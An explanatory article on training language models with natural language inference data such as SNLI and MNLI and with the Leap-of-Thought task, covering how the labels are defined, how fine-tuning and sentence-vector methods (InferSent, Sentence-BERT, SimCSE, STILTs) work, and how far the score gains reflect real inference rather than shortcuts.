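# Training language models on entailment and implicit-knowledge reasoning: SNLI, MNLI and Leap-of-Thought

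## What entailment training is meant to teach

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the *hypothesis*, is true given another, the *premise*. A system picks one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis is true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is false, and *neutral* if the premise doesn't settle whether it is true or false. An older name for the task is recognising textual entailment (RTE).

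Computational linguists first used NLI to test language software. Since 2015 they have also used it to train language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text. They train the models on hundreds of thousands of labelled sentence pairs and hope that this will improve their reasoning in general. A related line of work, which began with Leap-of-Thought in 2020, trains models to combine a rule written in the input with a fact that the model already stores. Scores rose in both lines of work, but it is harder to tell what the gains show about reasoning. That depends on what the labels record, how a model learns from them and which tests it is then given.

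### What the labels record

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave crowdworkers a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field", with a sample sentence for each label. "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the caption doesn't establish whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

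That last label is correct only if both sentences describe the same dogs. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. But if annotators always assumed a shared event, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would contradict one about somebody's lunch. SNLI, the dataset from this work, avoids most such cases by tying both sentences to one scene.

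The standard for entailment is also looser than a logician's. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) counts a text as entailing a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. A common definition in formal semantics is stricter and requires the hypothesis to hold in every possible circumstance in which the text holds. One of the paper's examples meets only the first definition. The text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. He could have died of his wounds in 1994, but the annotators marked the pair as true. Annotators could also use common background knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO, but not specialised facts, such as the price Yahoo paid for a particular firm.

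Formal logic has a stricter standard for entailment than NLI does. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a logical entailment holds under any reinterpretation of the non-logical words. "Rex is brown and Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is a dog" whatever "brown" and "dog" mean. "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal" only because of what "dog" and "animal" mean, but it still counts as entailment in NLI. The paper calls deciding labels by what typical annotators perceive "entailment by democracy". This is almost literally true of SNLI's test examples, where the label is the majority choice of five people, who often disagree. A model that scores well has therefore matched the judgement of ordinary readers, which only partly overlaps with valid inference.

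Before SNLI, the labelled collections were small. The first RTE challenge offered 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, with only two labels, true and false. *The third PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and Dagan, 2006) added a pilot task that separated contradictions from unknowns. SICK, from 2014, had 4,500 training pairs, too few to train the neural networks of the time.

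### How a model learns from labels

Training usually has two stages, as it did for BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018. In *pretraining*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source. Neither exercise needs human labels. In *fine-tuning*, they trained the pretrained network further on a smaller labelled dataset for a single task.

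For NLI the two sentences form one input. A special marker opens the sequence, then comes the premise, then a separator, then the hypothesis. The network processes the whole sequence together, so it can relate "dogs" in one sentence directly to "animals" in the other. At the position of the opening marker it produces a list of *H* numbers, the vector *C*, which stands for the pair as a whole. Fine-tuning adds one small matrix of weights, *W*, with a row for each of the *K* labels (three, for NLI). Multiplying *C* by *W* gives a score *s* for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

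p(k) = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3)]

Training then minimises the *cross-entropy* between these probabilities and the labels that people assigned. For one pair with correct label y, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. Over N pairs it is the average:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(y_i | premise_i, hypothesis_i)

Suppose the model produces scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for the sentence about the two dogs and "There are animals outdoors." The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 1.649 and 0.368, which sum to 9.406. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the probabilities.

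| Label | Score | Probability | Loss if this label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2.0 | 0.786 | 0.241 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.175 | 1.741 |
| Contradiction | −1.0 | 0.039 | 3.241 |

The correct label is entailment, so the loss is −ln 0.786, or 0.241. A model that gave each label a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.099. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is that label's probability, with 1 subtracted if the label is correct. Here the slopes are −0.214 for entailment and 0.175 and 0.039 for the other two labels. The training algorithm uses these slopes to reduce the loss, adjusting the weights to raise the score for entailment and lower the other two.

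The loss depends on the premise and hypothesis only through the probability the network gives the correct label. Suppose one network compares dogs with animals, while another has only learned that the word "outdoors" tends to go with entailment. If both give the correct label a probability of 0.786, their losses are identical. The labels don't include reasons, so training can reinforce any procedure that lowers the loss.

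The larger BERT has 340 million parameters, of which only 3,072 are in *W*. Devlin and colleagues passed over each dataset three times in batches of 32. For MNLI, SNLI's successor, which has roughly 393,000 training pairs, that makes about 37,000 updates. These updates change all the parameters, starting from the values set by pretraining. A high score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect abilities that the model already had and that the labelled pairs only connected to three outputs.

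### Knowledge in the input and knowledge in the parameters

Even the dog example requires knowing that dogs are animals, which the caption doesn't state. A human reader supplies this fact without noticing, but a model must have it stored. *Explicit knowledge* is the facts and rules written in the model's input, and *implicit knowledge* is the facts held in its parameters, mostly from pretraining. *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the two with the question of whether a whale has a belly button. The model answered wrongly when given only the question. When the input also included the rule that mammals have belly buttons, the model could combine that rule with its implicit knowledge that a whale is a mammal, and it answered correctly.

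Recent papers mostly use the terms *context* and *parametric* knowledge. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) distinguishes the two with a prompt that contradicts a fact the model has stored. The prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy and then repeats the query, so the answer "Italy" indicates context knowledge and "France" indicates parametric knowledge. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that when the two conflict, models rely more on parametric knowledge as the input grows longer.

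Stored facts are also harder to reason from than written ones. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) lists several known limits: an edit to one stored fact does not spread to the facts that follow from it, and a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically answer "B is A".

Ordinary NLI data mix the two kinds of knowledge. SNLI's instructions told workers to use both the caption and what they knew about the world, so a model that gives a wrong label may have lacked a fact or failed to apply one it had. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, note the same difficulty in tests of commonsense reasoning and recommend first testing the required knowledge by itself, then adjusting the scores accordingly.

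### Why inference looked like good practice

Entailment training rests on the hypothesis that a model trained on labelled inferences will learn a general ability to relate statements, which it can then use on tasks and subjects absent from the training data. One reason to expect this came from *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*, in which Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues argued in 2003 that detecting entailment and contradiction is a minimal measure of whether a system understands text. Dagan and colleagues hoped for entailment "engines" that could serve as modules in question answering, summarisation and other applications, since all of these have to recognise when one text supports another. Bowman and colleagues made the stronger claim that nearly all questions about meaning in language reduce to questions of entailment and contradiction in context, and so training on NLI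 "can provide rich domain-general semantic representations".

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), who introduced MNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, added the argument that NLI tests language understanding without a separate engineering problem to confuse the result. A system for translation or question answering must understand language and also solve some other hard problem, such as retrieving things from memory. An NLI system needs only the meanings of the sentences, but to label them correctly it must handle quantifiers, tense, belief, ambiguity and much else.

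Doing well on SNLI or MNLI may require far less than the full grasp of meaning that labelling every conceivable pair of sentences might require, because a model only has to label the pairs that crowdworkers wrote. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) distinguishes hypotheses that follow from the wording and grammar of the premise from those that need a further step, such as logical reasoning or world knowledge. It reports that 9.33% of entailments in SNLI and 3.68% in MNLI need the further step, so by that count most of the practice is in recognising paraphrase.

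Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) nonetheless found early experimental support in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*. They borrowed an approach from computer vision, where researchers train a network on the labelled photographs of ImageNet and reuse what it has learned on other tasks. They trained networks on SNLI to turn a sentence into a vector, then fed the vectors to simple classifiers for twelve other tasks. The SNLI vectors beat those from methods that learn without labels, and training on NLI also did better than training on the other supervised tasks they tried. They attributed this to NLI being a "high-level understanding task" that involves reasoning about meaning. However, six of the twelve tasks involve sorting single sentences, for example into favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and a model can improve at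 that without getting better at relating one statement to another.

### Four claims that a higher score might support

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the capability itself. This leaves out what psychologists call *construct validity*, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing of interest. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of it. For entailment training, part of the problem is that "the model got better at inference" can mean four things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

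*Held-out accuracy* is the most modest goal. The model labels unseen examples from the same dataset, and so from the same workers following the same instructions. The first thing to check is sampling error. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points on the 800 test pairs of the first RTE challenge and under half a point on SNLI's 10,000. But even a large test set doesn't show how the model will do on examples unlike those in the dataset. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews many models that had top scores on random splits of a dataset but failed when the test examples differed systematically from the training examples.

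*Transfer* means improvement on other tasks. Networks with higher held-out accuracy don't always transfer better. Among the networks that Conneau and colleagues compared, one scored 82.5% on SNLI's test set and averaged 82.1% on the transfer tasks, while another scored 78.2% on SNLI but averaged 83.1% on the transfer tasks. The researchers suspected that some networks adapt too closely to the peculiarities of the training data. Evidence for transfer also needs a comparison with a similar amount of training on something other than inference, because extra training on almost any labelled data might help.

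*Robustness* means still succeeding when shortcuts are removed. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution without the intended inference. Trying to prevent one shortcut can create another. Annotators for the first RTE challenge were instructed to avoid a strong link between entailment and shared words, but they overcorrected, and among pairs with very high word overlap, false pairs outnumbered true ones. Dagan and colleagues say this pattern affected the design or performance of some competing systems. Researchers can test only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. They can build examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, or withhold the premise and see how much of the score remains.

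*Composition* is success on new combinations of skills or facts. A model might practise recalling what kind of animal a whale is, separately practise applying rules written in its input, and then face a question that requires both, such as whether a whale has a belly button. Talmor and colleagues make this claim for their models, and of the four it comes nearest to what people usually mean by reasoning. It is also the hardest to establish, because the combination has to be new to the model. Fine-tuning data are easy to search, but pretraining text runs to billions of words, and if it included a sentence about whales and belly buttons, a right answer may be only recall.

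## SNLI: training on 570,000 caption pairs

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times as many as any earlier collection of its kind. That was enough data for neural networks to compete with hand-designed systems on entailment. Researchers also used SNLI to produce *sentence vectors*, lists of numbers that represent whole sentences and that other programs can reuse. Early experiments suggested that a model could do well at both tasks with much less inference than the labels seem to require.

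### How the corpus was written

Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses. Every caption needed all three, so the labels are almost evenly balanced and a model that always gives the same answer scores about 33%. Workers could write whatever they liked, including fragments, and their hypotheses average 8.3 words, compared with 14.1 for the captions.

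The captions came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for 30,000 photos. They were written by people other than the photographers, so they mostly describe what is visible, whereas a photographer might have written "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula". A literal description gives workers something definite to confirm or deny and helps keep both sentences about the same scene. Bowman and colleagues withheld the photos so that the text alone would determine the label.

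They then checked about 57,000 pairs, including all 20,000 in the development and test sets. Four more workers, from a pool of about 30 trusted ones, labelled each pair, giving it five labels including the one from the worker who wrote the hypothesis. All five agreed on 58.3% of the pairs, and on 2% no label had a majority. For the caption "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. Agreement was lowest for neutral. Its Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

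The majority confirmed the author's label for 91.2% of the checked pairs. Most of the 550,152 training pairs have only the author's label. If they resemble the checked pairs, a majority vote would fail to confirm about one in eleven of their labels.

### A near-tie between word features and a neural network

One of the first models Bowman and colleagues trained was a simple classifier that learns a weight for each of many features. Some features measure how many words the two sentences share and how much they differ in length. Others record whether a particular word or two-word phrase appears in the hypothesis, or whether one appears in the premise and another in the hypothesis. The classifier's only information about grammar comes from parts of speech and adjacent words. It scored 78.2% on the test set, and 50.4% without the features that record particular words.

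The paper's best neural network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal memory. It turned the premise and hypothesis separately into vectors of 100 numbers each. A small network then predicted the label from the two vectors, scoring 77.6%. The gap of 0.6 points is hardly meaningful, since the LSTM's score moved by up to half a point between checks late in training.

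An LSTM can in principle represent how words combine, so the near-tie suggests that training on SNLI did little to encourage this. A version that added up the word vectors in each sentence, ignoring word order, scored 75.3%. The classifier's most heavily weighted features show how matching words and phrases can often predict the label. After only 100 training examples, it had learned to associate "playing" in the premise with "outside" in the hypothesis, and "a banana" with "person eating". People also play indoors, but most of the Flickr30k scenes are outdoors, so the first association usually gives the right label.

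The two models shared some revealing errors, although their equal scores don't prove that they used the same rules. All the models judged that "A man bit a dog" follows from a caption about a German shepherd biting a man in padded arm protection. They also judged that a girl who throws sand toward the ocean "can't stand the ocean", an error Bowman and colleagues attributed to an association between "throws" and "can't stand".

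The LSTM was improving faster than the classifier as the training data grew, which suggested that neural networks would overtake it. They did, mostly because their design changed. In *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016) reached 88.6% with a model that compares each word of one sentence with the words of the other before classifying the pair. In their survey of earlier results, networks that encode each sentence separately as a vector reached at most 84.6%. A small word-matching model that ignored word order reached 86.3%, so even a score in the high eighties is not evidence that a model understands who did what to whom. General-purpose language models now reach similar scores without task-specific fine-tuning. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 32B scored 90.8% on MNLI with no examples in its prompt.

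### The first transfer experiment

Bowman and colleagues also tested whether training on SNLI helps with another entailment dataset, SICK. It has the same three labels and also describes everyday scenes, but has only 4,500 training pairs. They trained the LSTM on SNLI, then started training on SICK from its weights. Only the final layer and the vectors for words absent from SNLI started from scratch. They also carried over the training algorithm's record of past updates, which kept the first steps on SICK small so that training wouldn't quickly overwrite what the network had learned from SNLI.

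| Model | Training data | Accuracy on SICK test |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | SNLI only | 46.7% |
| LSTM | SICK only | 71.3% |
| LSTM | SNLI, then SICK | 80.8% |
| Classifier, shared words and length only | SICK only | 69.6% |
| Classifier, all word features | SICK only | 77.8% |

The 46.7% score shows that the skill learned on SNLI did not carry over directly, even to the same task on similar sentences. The network labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspected that SNLI's and SICK's annotators had seen the task presented differently. If so, the network had learned SNLI's convention for what counts as a contradiction.

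Trained on SICK alone, the LSTM got every training pair right but only 71.3% of the test pairs, which means it had largely memorised the training set. It did barely better than a classifier that uses only shared words and sentence length.

Training on SNLI first added 9.5 points. The result was the best so far for a neural network without extra components, and close to the 84.6% scored by the best system of any kind. The network had evidently learned something from SNLI that it could not learn from 4,500 pairs. But apart from its word vectors, the LSTM had started from random weights, so it also had to learn from SNLI how to read an English sentence. The experiment included no comparison with training on a similar number of captions for another purpose, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from practice at inference.

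The same method failed on RTE-3, the third of the older textual entailment challenges, where no way of training the network gave a competitive score. Bowman and colleagues blamed the small training set of 800 pairs and the unfamiliar genre of the text. The benefit of SNLI therefore depended on having enough training examples from the new task, and probably also on how closely the new sentences resembled photo captions.

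### InferSent

In 2017, Conneau and colleagues extended the work on transfer by testing SNLI-trained sentence vectors on twelve other tasks. Their *encoder*, the network that produces the vectors, became known as InferSent.

It begins with GloVe vectors, which represent each word by 300 numbers derived from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. One LSTM reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards. Joining their outputs gives a vector of 4,096 numbers for each word. *Max pooling* then keeps the largest value across all the words in each of the 4,096 positions, so sentences of any length become vectors of the same size.

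During training, the same encoder turns the premise into a vector *u* and the hypothesis into a vector *v*. A classifier receives four things joined end to end:

[u ; v ; |u − v| ; u * v]

The third and fourth parts are the absolute difference and the product of the two vectors, calculated position by position. If *u* begins (0.9, 0.2) and *v* begins (0.7, −0.5), the differences are (0.2, 0.7) and the products are (0.63, −0.10). A small difference and a positive product indicate that the sentences agree in that position. The classifier predicts one of the three labels, and training uses its errors to adjust both the classifier and the encoder. After training, Conneau and colleagues discarded the classifier and kept the encoder.

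In the tests on other tasks, the main baseline was SkipThought, an encoder that learns without labels by predicting the sentences before and after a given one. The best version of SkipThought had trained for a month on 64 million sentences, while InferSent trained on SNLI in less than a day.

| Task | Average of GloVe vectors | InferSent's network, untrained | SkipThought, best version | InferSent, trained on SNLI |
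|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, favourable or not | 78.7 | 77.5 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| Product reviews, favourable or not | 78.5 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Subjective or objective | 91.6 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 92.1 |
| Type of question | 83.6 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| SICK entailment | 78.6 | 83.4 | 79.5 | 86.3 |
| Similarity of two sentences (correlation) | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

InferSent beat SkipThought on most tasks, narrowly on those with single sentences and by much more on those that relate two sentences. Adding MNLI, which covers many more genres than captions, raised the two review scores by another 1.2 and 1.7 points but left SICK entailment at 86.3%.

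Training on SNLI accounts for only part of these gains. The LSTMs in the untrained network's column have random weights, yet a simple classifier on top of them scored 83.4% on SICK, compared with 80.8% in the first transfer experiment. The untrained network therefore already had 2.6 points of InferSent's 5.5-point lead over that experiment, and training on SNLI added the other 2.9. Those 2.9 points seem to depend partly on the kind of training. When Conneau and colleagues trained the same network on labelled film reviews instead, it scored 83.1% on SICK, no better than with random weights, although the film-review dataset was smaller than SNLI.

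### How much of it was inference

Two years later, Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, compared InferSent more systematically with three kinds of random encoder, which combine pretrained word vectors using random, fixed weights. On ten tasks, the best random encoder for each task came within 1.7 points of a retrained InferSent on average. This is partly because of the encoders' size, since spreading the same information over thousands of dimensions makes it easier for a simple classifier to separate the classes. Wieting and Kiela concluded that most of the power of such systems comes from good word vectors. They also found that InferSent's original code had included the blank symbols used to pad short sentences in the pooling step. Their retrained version, which excluded the padding, scored 83.4% on product reviews instead of 86.3%.

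Training did help with detecting some finer properties of sentences, such as whether two clauses had been swapped. But on detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, one of the random encoders scored 62.9% and InferSent 57.3%, where guessing gives 50%.

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, had already found a consequence of this weakness. They generated sentence pairs, half entailments and half contradictions, whose label depends on word order. For example, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman", though the words are identical. An InferSent model with 84.8% accuracy on SNLI got 50.4% of these pairs right. It also scored 50.4% on pairs that swapped "more" for "less", and 45.2% on pairs that added "not".

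When the premise and hypothesis contained the same words, InferSent mostly predicted "entailment". That is a reasonable guess on SNLI, where only 8.5% of the thousand pairs with the most shared words are contradictions. Entailment classifiers turned out to use many such shortcuts.

Dasgupta and colleagues then retrained the network from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 of their comparison pairs. It got over 99% of new comparisons right and did as well as before on SNLI. The network had therefore been capable of tracking word order in these sentences, but SNLI had not required it. The new test pairs used the same sentence patterns as the added training pairs, with different words in the slots, so the improvement may not extend beyond comparisons of this form.

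### From inference to similarity

InferSent's successors used the same training data with different networks. BERT, a pretrained model from 2018, processes two sentences together, which is accurate but slow for search. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would mean processing nearly 50 million pairs, which takes about 65 hours. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, cut this to about five seconds by using BERT to compute one vector per sentence and comparing the vectors. They trained it much as Conneau and colleagues had trained InferSent, with one pass over SNLI and MNLI.

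Each score is the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between how close two sentence vectors are and how similar people rated the sentences. Across seven datasets, averaging BERT's own output vectors scored 54.8, worse than averaging GloVe vectors (61.3). InferSent scored 65.0. After NLI training, the smaller BERT scored 74.9. This gain of 20 points took less than 20 minutes of training, which is far too little to learn English. BERT probably already had most of the relevant information, and the NLI labels rearranged it so that distance between vectors corresponded to difference in meaning.

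Judging similarity is easier than judging inference, though, and models that do it well don't always reason well. Reimers and Gurevych also tested arguments from online debates, where two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. InferSent's correlation was 26.6, compared with 34.0 for averaged GloVe vectors and 43.0 for a method that only counts words.

Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, dropped the three-way classification. They used *contrastive learning*, which pulls the vectors of related sentences together and pushes others apart. Each training example has a premise with vector *h*, its entailed hypothesis *h⁺* and its contradiction *h⁻*. For premise *i* in a batch of *N*, the loss is:

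ℓ_i = −log [ exp(sim(h_i, h_i⁺)/τ) / Σ_j ( exp(sim(h_i, h_j⁺)/τ) + exp(sim(h_i, h_j⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here *sim* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates close candidates, and the sum runs over the whole batch. The loss is low when the premise is closer to its own entailed hypothesis than to every other hypothesis in the batch, including its own contradiction.

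Gao and colleagues also measured how much the labels contribute by varying which pairs the model learned to represent similarly. The scores are correlations with human similarity ratings on one development set.

| Pairs pulled together | Score |
|---|---|
| The same sentence twice, with random noise in the network | 82.5 |
| Two captions of the same photo | 81.4 |
| Premise and contradiction | 77.6 |
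| Premise and neutral hypothesis | 82.9 |
| Premise and entailed hypothesis | 84.9 |
| Premise and entailed hypothesis, with contradictions pushed away | 86.2 |

This is a much better control than the earlier studies had. The neutral and entailed hypotheses come from the same workers and the same captions, with 314,000 pairs of each, so the two-point difference between them must come from the labeled relation. Pushing contradictions away adds another 1.3 points. However, a model with no labels had already reached 82.5.

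The method also discards the direction of entailment, which is part of what makes it an inference. A sentence about dogs in a field entails one about animals outdoors, but the reverse doesn't hold. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference. The model therefore learns from the labels something closer to a refined sense of paraphrase.

### NLI data in later sentence vectors

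Researchers continued to train sentence vectors on NLI data, but it made up a shrinking share of the mixture. By 2023 they were replacing the human-written pairs, and *Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings from Scratch* (2023) describes a method that generates the entailed and contradictory sentences artificially. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) fine-tunes its models on NLI along with web search, question answering, translation and other data. A survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), lists SNLI and MNLI among dozens of training datasets. Many recent academic models train on a shared collection of about 1.5 million retrieval examples, according to *Causal2Vec* (2025), while companies often add large amounts of unpublished or synthetic data.

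Some researchers still use entailment data to teach models distinctions that ordinary sentence vectors capture poorly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains a model on sentences from SNLI, MNLI and three other sources to place "I will probably go to school" nearer to "I will go to school" than "I will not go to school". *One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (2025) gives each sentence one vector for its explicit meaning and another for what it implies, using a dataset that labels the two kinds of entailment separately.

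The larger change is that models now learn most of what they need during pretraining. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an extra stage of contrastive training on text pairs raised an older model's retrieval score by 8.2 points but made almost no difference to a model based on the large language model Mistral-7B.

Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, separated the two influences by giving several models the same sentence-vector training, with SNLI and MNLI in the English mixture. Two of the English models had a billion parameters each and had learned to predict the next word. One had learned from about 20 billion words and word pieces, and it averaged 52.9 on a broad set of sentence-vector tasks. The other had learned from about 10 trillion, in English and Japanese, and averaged 57.6. A third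 model, which had learned by filling in hidden words in the smaller body of text, scored 54.8.

Before the sentence-vector training, Okada and colleagues had also fine-tuned a copy of each model on MNLI. The scores were 75.4%, 87.6% and 82.1%, which ranked the models in the same order as the quality of their vectors. Tests of similarity and commonsense reasoning also gave this order, so the pattern isn't specific to inference. It does suggest that a model's ability to learn NLI now depends heavily on its pretraining, and that the labelled pairs mainly help bring that ability out.

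## MNLI as a training stage before other tasks

SNLI's premises are photo captions, which describe what is visible at one moment, so the dataset contains little about beliefs, possibilities or the order of events. Williams and colleagues built MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference, or MultiNLI) to cover more of the language, while keeping SNLI's three labels and its way of collecting hypotheses. From 2018, researchers used MNLI as an extra training stage between pretraining and the target task, which added more than ten points on one task. They disagreed about whether the models had learned to infer or had only become easier to fine-tune.

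### Ten genres, five of them held out

MNLI's premises come from ten genres of written and spoken English. Five appear in the training set: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five appear only in the development and test sets: face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and short pieces about language from *Verbatim*. The training set has 392,702 pairs, and each genre has another 2,000 for development and 2,000 for testing.

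As with SNLI, workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, but with instructions and examples adapted to the genre. MNLI's premises average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI, and their language is more varied. About 31% of MNLI's development pairs contain a negation, compared with 5% of SNLI's. Verbs of belief such as "know" and "think" appear in 19% of MNLI's pairs and modal verbs such as "should" in 28%, while each appears in less than 1% of SNLI's.

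Williams and colleagues worried that annotators would agree less on premises that did not describe a concrete scene, because it is harder to tell whether two abstract sentences concern the same event. To their surprise, agreement hardly changed, with all five labels matching on 58.2% of the checked pairs, compared with 58.3% for SNLI. Some pairs were still debatable. For the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", three of the four checkers chose neutral and one chose entailment.

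### Transfer to new genres and back to captions

ESIM, the network by Chen and colleagues that compares the two sentences word by word, was the strongest of the first models tested on MNLI. A model that always gives the most frequent label would score between 34% and 37% on each of these test sets.

| ESIM's training data | SNLI | MNLI, genres seen in training | MNLI, unseen genres |
|---|---|---|---|
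| SNLI | 86.7% | – | – |
| MNLI | 60.7% | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| MNLI and a sample of SNLI | 79.7% | 72.4% | 71.9% |

ESIM did as well on the unseen genres as on the seen ones, since the 0.2-point difference is well within sampling error. So what it learned did not depend on the topics or style of the five training genres. But the same pool of workers wrote hypotheses for all ten genres under nearly the same instructions, and any habit they had when writing contradictions would help the model just as much on the unseen genres. Some genres are also similar to each other. A simpler model trained only on telephone conversations scored 63% on face-to-face conversations, nearly a point higher than on telephone conversations.

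ESIM scored 26 points lower on SNLI when trained on MNLI than when trained on SNLI, although SNLI's sentences are shorter and simpler. SNLI's captions may be unlike any of MNLI's ten genres, or the two sets of annotators may have had different conventions for what counts as a contradiction. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Adding SNLI to the training data recovered 19 of the 26 points but did not improve accuracy on MNLI.

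### The STILTs procedure

If a skill doesn't carry over directly, it may still give a model a better starting point for learning the next task. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, tested this idea on pretrained models. STILTs stands for "Supplementary Training on Intermediate Labeled-data Tasks", and the procedure has three steps:

1. Start with a pretrained model. For the main results this was the larger BERT.
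2. Add an output layer with random weights and fine-tune the whole network on a large labelled dataset, such as MNLI, for up to three passes.
3. Swap in a new random output layer for the target task, restart the training algorithm, and fine-tune the whole network again for up to three passes over the target's own training data.

Unlike InferSent's method, this one keeps training the whole network in the last step. The target tasks came from GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks whose scores are averaged into an overall score. The table gives BERT's development scores on six of them. RTE here combines data from several of the older textual entailment challenges. In MRPC and STS, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In SST, it classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. In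 CoLA, it judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and the score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Intermediate training | RTE | MRPC | STS | QNLI | SST | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 92.5 | 62.1 |
| MNLI | 83.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 93.2 | 59.8 |
| SNLI | 80.1 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 92.7 | 57.0 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 74.7 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 93.1 | 56.8 |
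| Real or scrambled sentence | 59.6 | 82.8 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 92.1 | 52.4 |

Training on MNLI first raised the RTE score by 13.4 points and changed the scores on the other tasks much less. The GLUE development average rose from 80.8 to 82.4. RTE is one of the nine tasks in that average, so its gain accounts for about 1.5 of the 1.6 points.

For each task in the test set, Phang and colleagues used whichever intermediate training had worked best in development, or none if that had worked best. The overall score rose from 80.4 to 81.8, the highest at the time. RTE rose from 70.1 to 80.1, which accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.4-point overall gain. CoLA also rose, from 60.5 to 62.1, even though its model had no intermediate training. A likely reason is that they had picked the best of 100 training runs.

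When each target task was limited to 1,000 training examples, training on MNLI first raised RTE from 69.0 to 82.7 and QNLI from 77.0 to 79.0, but lowered CoLA from 54.0 to 44.0. With so few examples, the model depends more on its starting point, so the MNLI stage can help or hurt it more.

The last row of the table is a control for the effect of extra training itself. Phang and colleagues took 600,000 sentences from books that BERT had already seen in pretraining, swapped two to four pairs of words in half of them, and trained BERT to spot the scrambled ones. This lowered its scores on all six tasks, so extra training on a large labelled dataset is not enough by itself to raise scores.

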